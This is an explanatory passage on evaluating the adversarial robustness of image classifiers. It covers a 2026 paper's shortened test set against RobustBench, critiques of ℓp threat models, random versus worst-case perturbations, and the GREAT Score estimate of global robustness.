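Researchers with little computing power often shorten the test. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, the 2026 paper that proposes a partly discrete layer, used a quarter of the CIFAR test images and 40 attack steps instead of 100. It also left out the FAB attack, on the grounds that it posed no threat to the tested networks. The paper describes these shortcuts and estimates that they raise measured accuracy by about 0.5 points above RobustBench's figures.

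Its baseline results can be compared with the leaderboard:

| Network | RobustBench | Shortened test | Shortened test, new layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 74.1% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 67.73% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 59.68% | 58.3% | 60.6% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B | 34.40% | 33.0% | 35.7% |

On ImageNet, the shortened test gave lower accuracies than RobustBench for these two networks, probably because the paper drew a different sample of 5,000 images. Using fewer steps cannot be the cause, because a weaker attack on the same images leaves accuracy the same or higher. On CIFAR-10 the paper used 2,500 images, which gives a standard error of about 0.9 points, so chance could easily hide a half-point effect from shortening the test.

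The comparison is fair only if the shortcuts weakened the attack equally on the networks with and without the new layer. The paper argues that testing both under the same settings is enough, but the new layer obstructs gradients, as the paper points out, and attacks with approximate gradients tend to need more steps. Cutting the steps to 40 may therefore help the new layer more than the baseline. The reported gains of 2.1 to 2.7 points in the table are also about as large as the gains MeanSparse appeared to achieve before adaptive attacks removed them.

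The reported 76.4% is 2.7 points above RobustBench's leading CIFAR-10 score, but the two figures come from different tests. Ranking them together would require a run on all the images, with more steps and attacks designed for the layer.

### What an ℓp score means for security and perception

Critics object that real attackers have no reason to keep a perturbation small in an ℓp norm, and that these norms match human perception poorly. For example, if a black 28 × 28 image contains a full-height white vertical line one pixel wide, moving the line by one pixel switches 56 pixels between 0 and 1, a perturbation of size 1 under ℓ∞ and about 7.5 under ℓ2. A person would barely notice the move, but it is far outside the radii used on MNIST, so high robust accuracy gives no assurance against it.

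Researchers have proposed alternatives that allow shifts and rotations, changes of colour, or changes in the internal representation of an image generator. Croce and colleagues accept the criticism in part, calling robustness to small ℓp perturbations "necessary but not sufficient". Their defence resembles an earlier argument by Carlini and colleagues that a precise, limited test is still worth passing. Anyone can check an adversarial example by computing the norm of the perturbation and running the classifier, without judging whether two images look alike. Croce and colleagues add that ℓp-robust networks are useful outside security, for example as starting points for training on other tasks.

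Whether ℓp robustness is necessary depends on what can happen to the input. An attacker who can set every pixel freely can also make small changes, so a network that fails the ℓp test is vulnerable to that attacker. A network may not need ℓp robustness to handle natural disturbances such as fog. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog, an ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, although its robust accuracy at 8/255 is zero. Three networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness got only 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% right. Croce and colleagues report that adversarial training helps on average over all the corruptions in that data set, but the fog results show that it can reduce accuracy on a particular corruption.

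The ℓp score is therefore best treated as a minimal test for systems whose attackers can control pixels. Passing it is weak evidence of robustness to attackers who use other changes, and a network that fails may still handle bad weather well.

### Random noise and inputs outside the test set

The minimum distance describes the worst direction, while random noise samples mostly harmless ones. For a linear classifier with two classes, suppose each coordinate receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If the classifier is right without noise, and ignoring the pixel limits, the probability of an error is

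$$P(\text{error})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d_2(x)}{\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Take a CIFAR-10 image with an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 and noise with σ = 0.1. The noise has a typical ℓ2 size of 5.5, eleven times the minimum distance, yet it causes an error only about once in 3.5 million trials. Nearly all of it points along the boundary instead of towards it.

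In a non-linear classifier, the minimum distance does not determine the probability that a random perturbation causes an error. Suppose two classifiers take two-dimensional inputs, and for each the nearest error is 0.1 away from a given input. The first errs everywhere beyond a straight line, and the second errs only inside a disc of radius 0.01. A random point within 0.2 of the input causes an error 20% of the time for the first classifier and 0.25% of the time for the second. The second may be adequate if perturbations are random, but an attacker can exploit either. Li and colleagues mention probabilistic robustness, which requires a classifier to be right for most perturbations and so lies between average and worst-case performance.

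All these figures describe robustness around particular images. No classifier that uses more than one class can be locally robust at every possible input, because inputs next to a decision boundary have a tiny minimum distance. Li and colleagues therefore define global robustness as the average minimum distance over all the images the data source could produce. The mean distance on a test set estimates this average if the test images are representative and the attack finds the true distances.

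GREAT Score estimates a classifier's average robustness without attacks. A generative model produces new images, and each one receives a score of √(π/2), about 1.25, times the gap between the probabilities of the true class and its strongest rival, or zero if the classifier is wrong. Averaging these scores requires only one forward pass through the classifier per image. On CIFAR-10, the method took up to 2,000 times less computation than AutoAttack and ranked the networks similarly.

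Li and colleagues describe the result as a certified lower bound on global ℓ2 robustness, but the formula does not give a valid bound for every classifier. Suppose a classifier sorts single pixels into dark and bright, with a boundary at 0.5, and always gives the correct class a probability of 1. Every input then scores 1.25, although none is more than 0.5 from the boundary. A valid bound also needs a limit on how fast the classifier's outputs can change.
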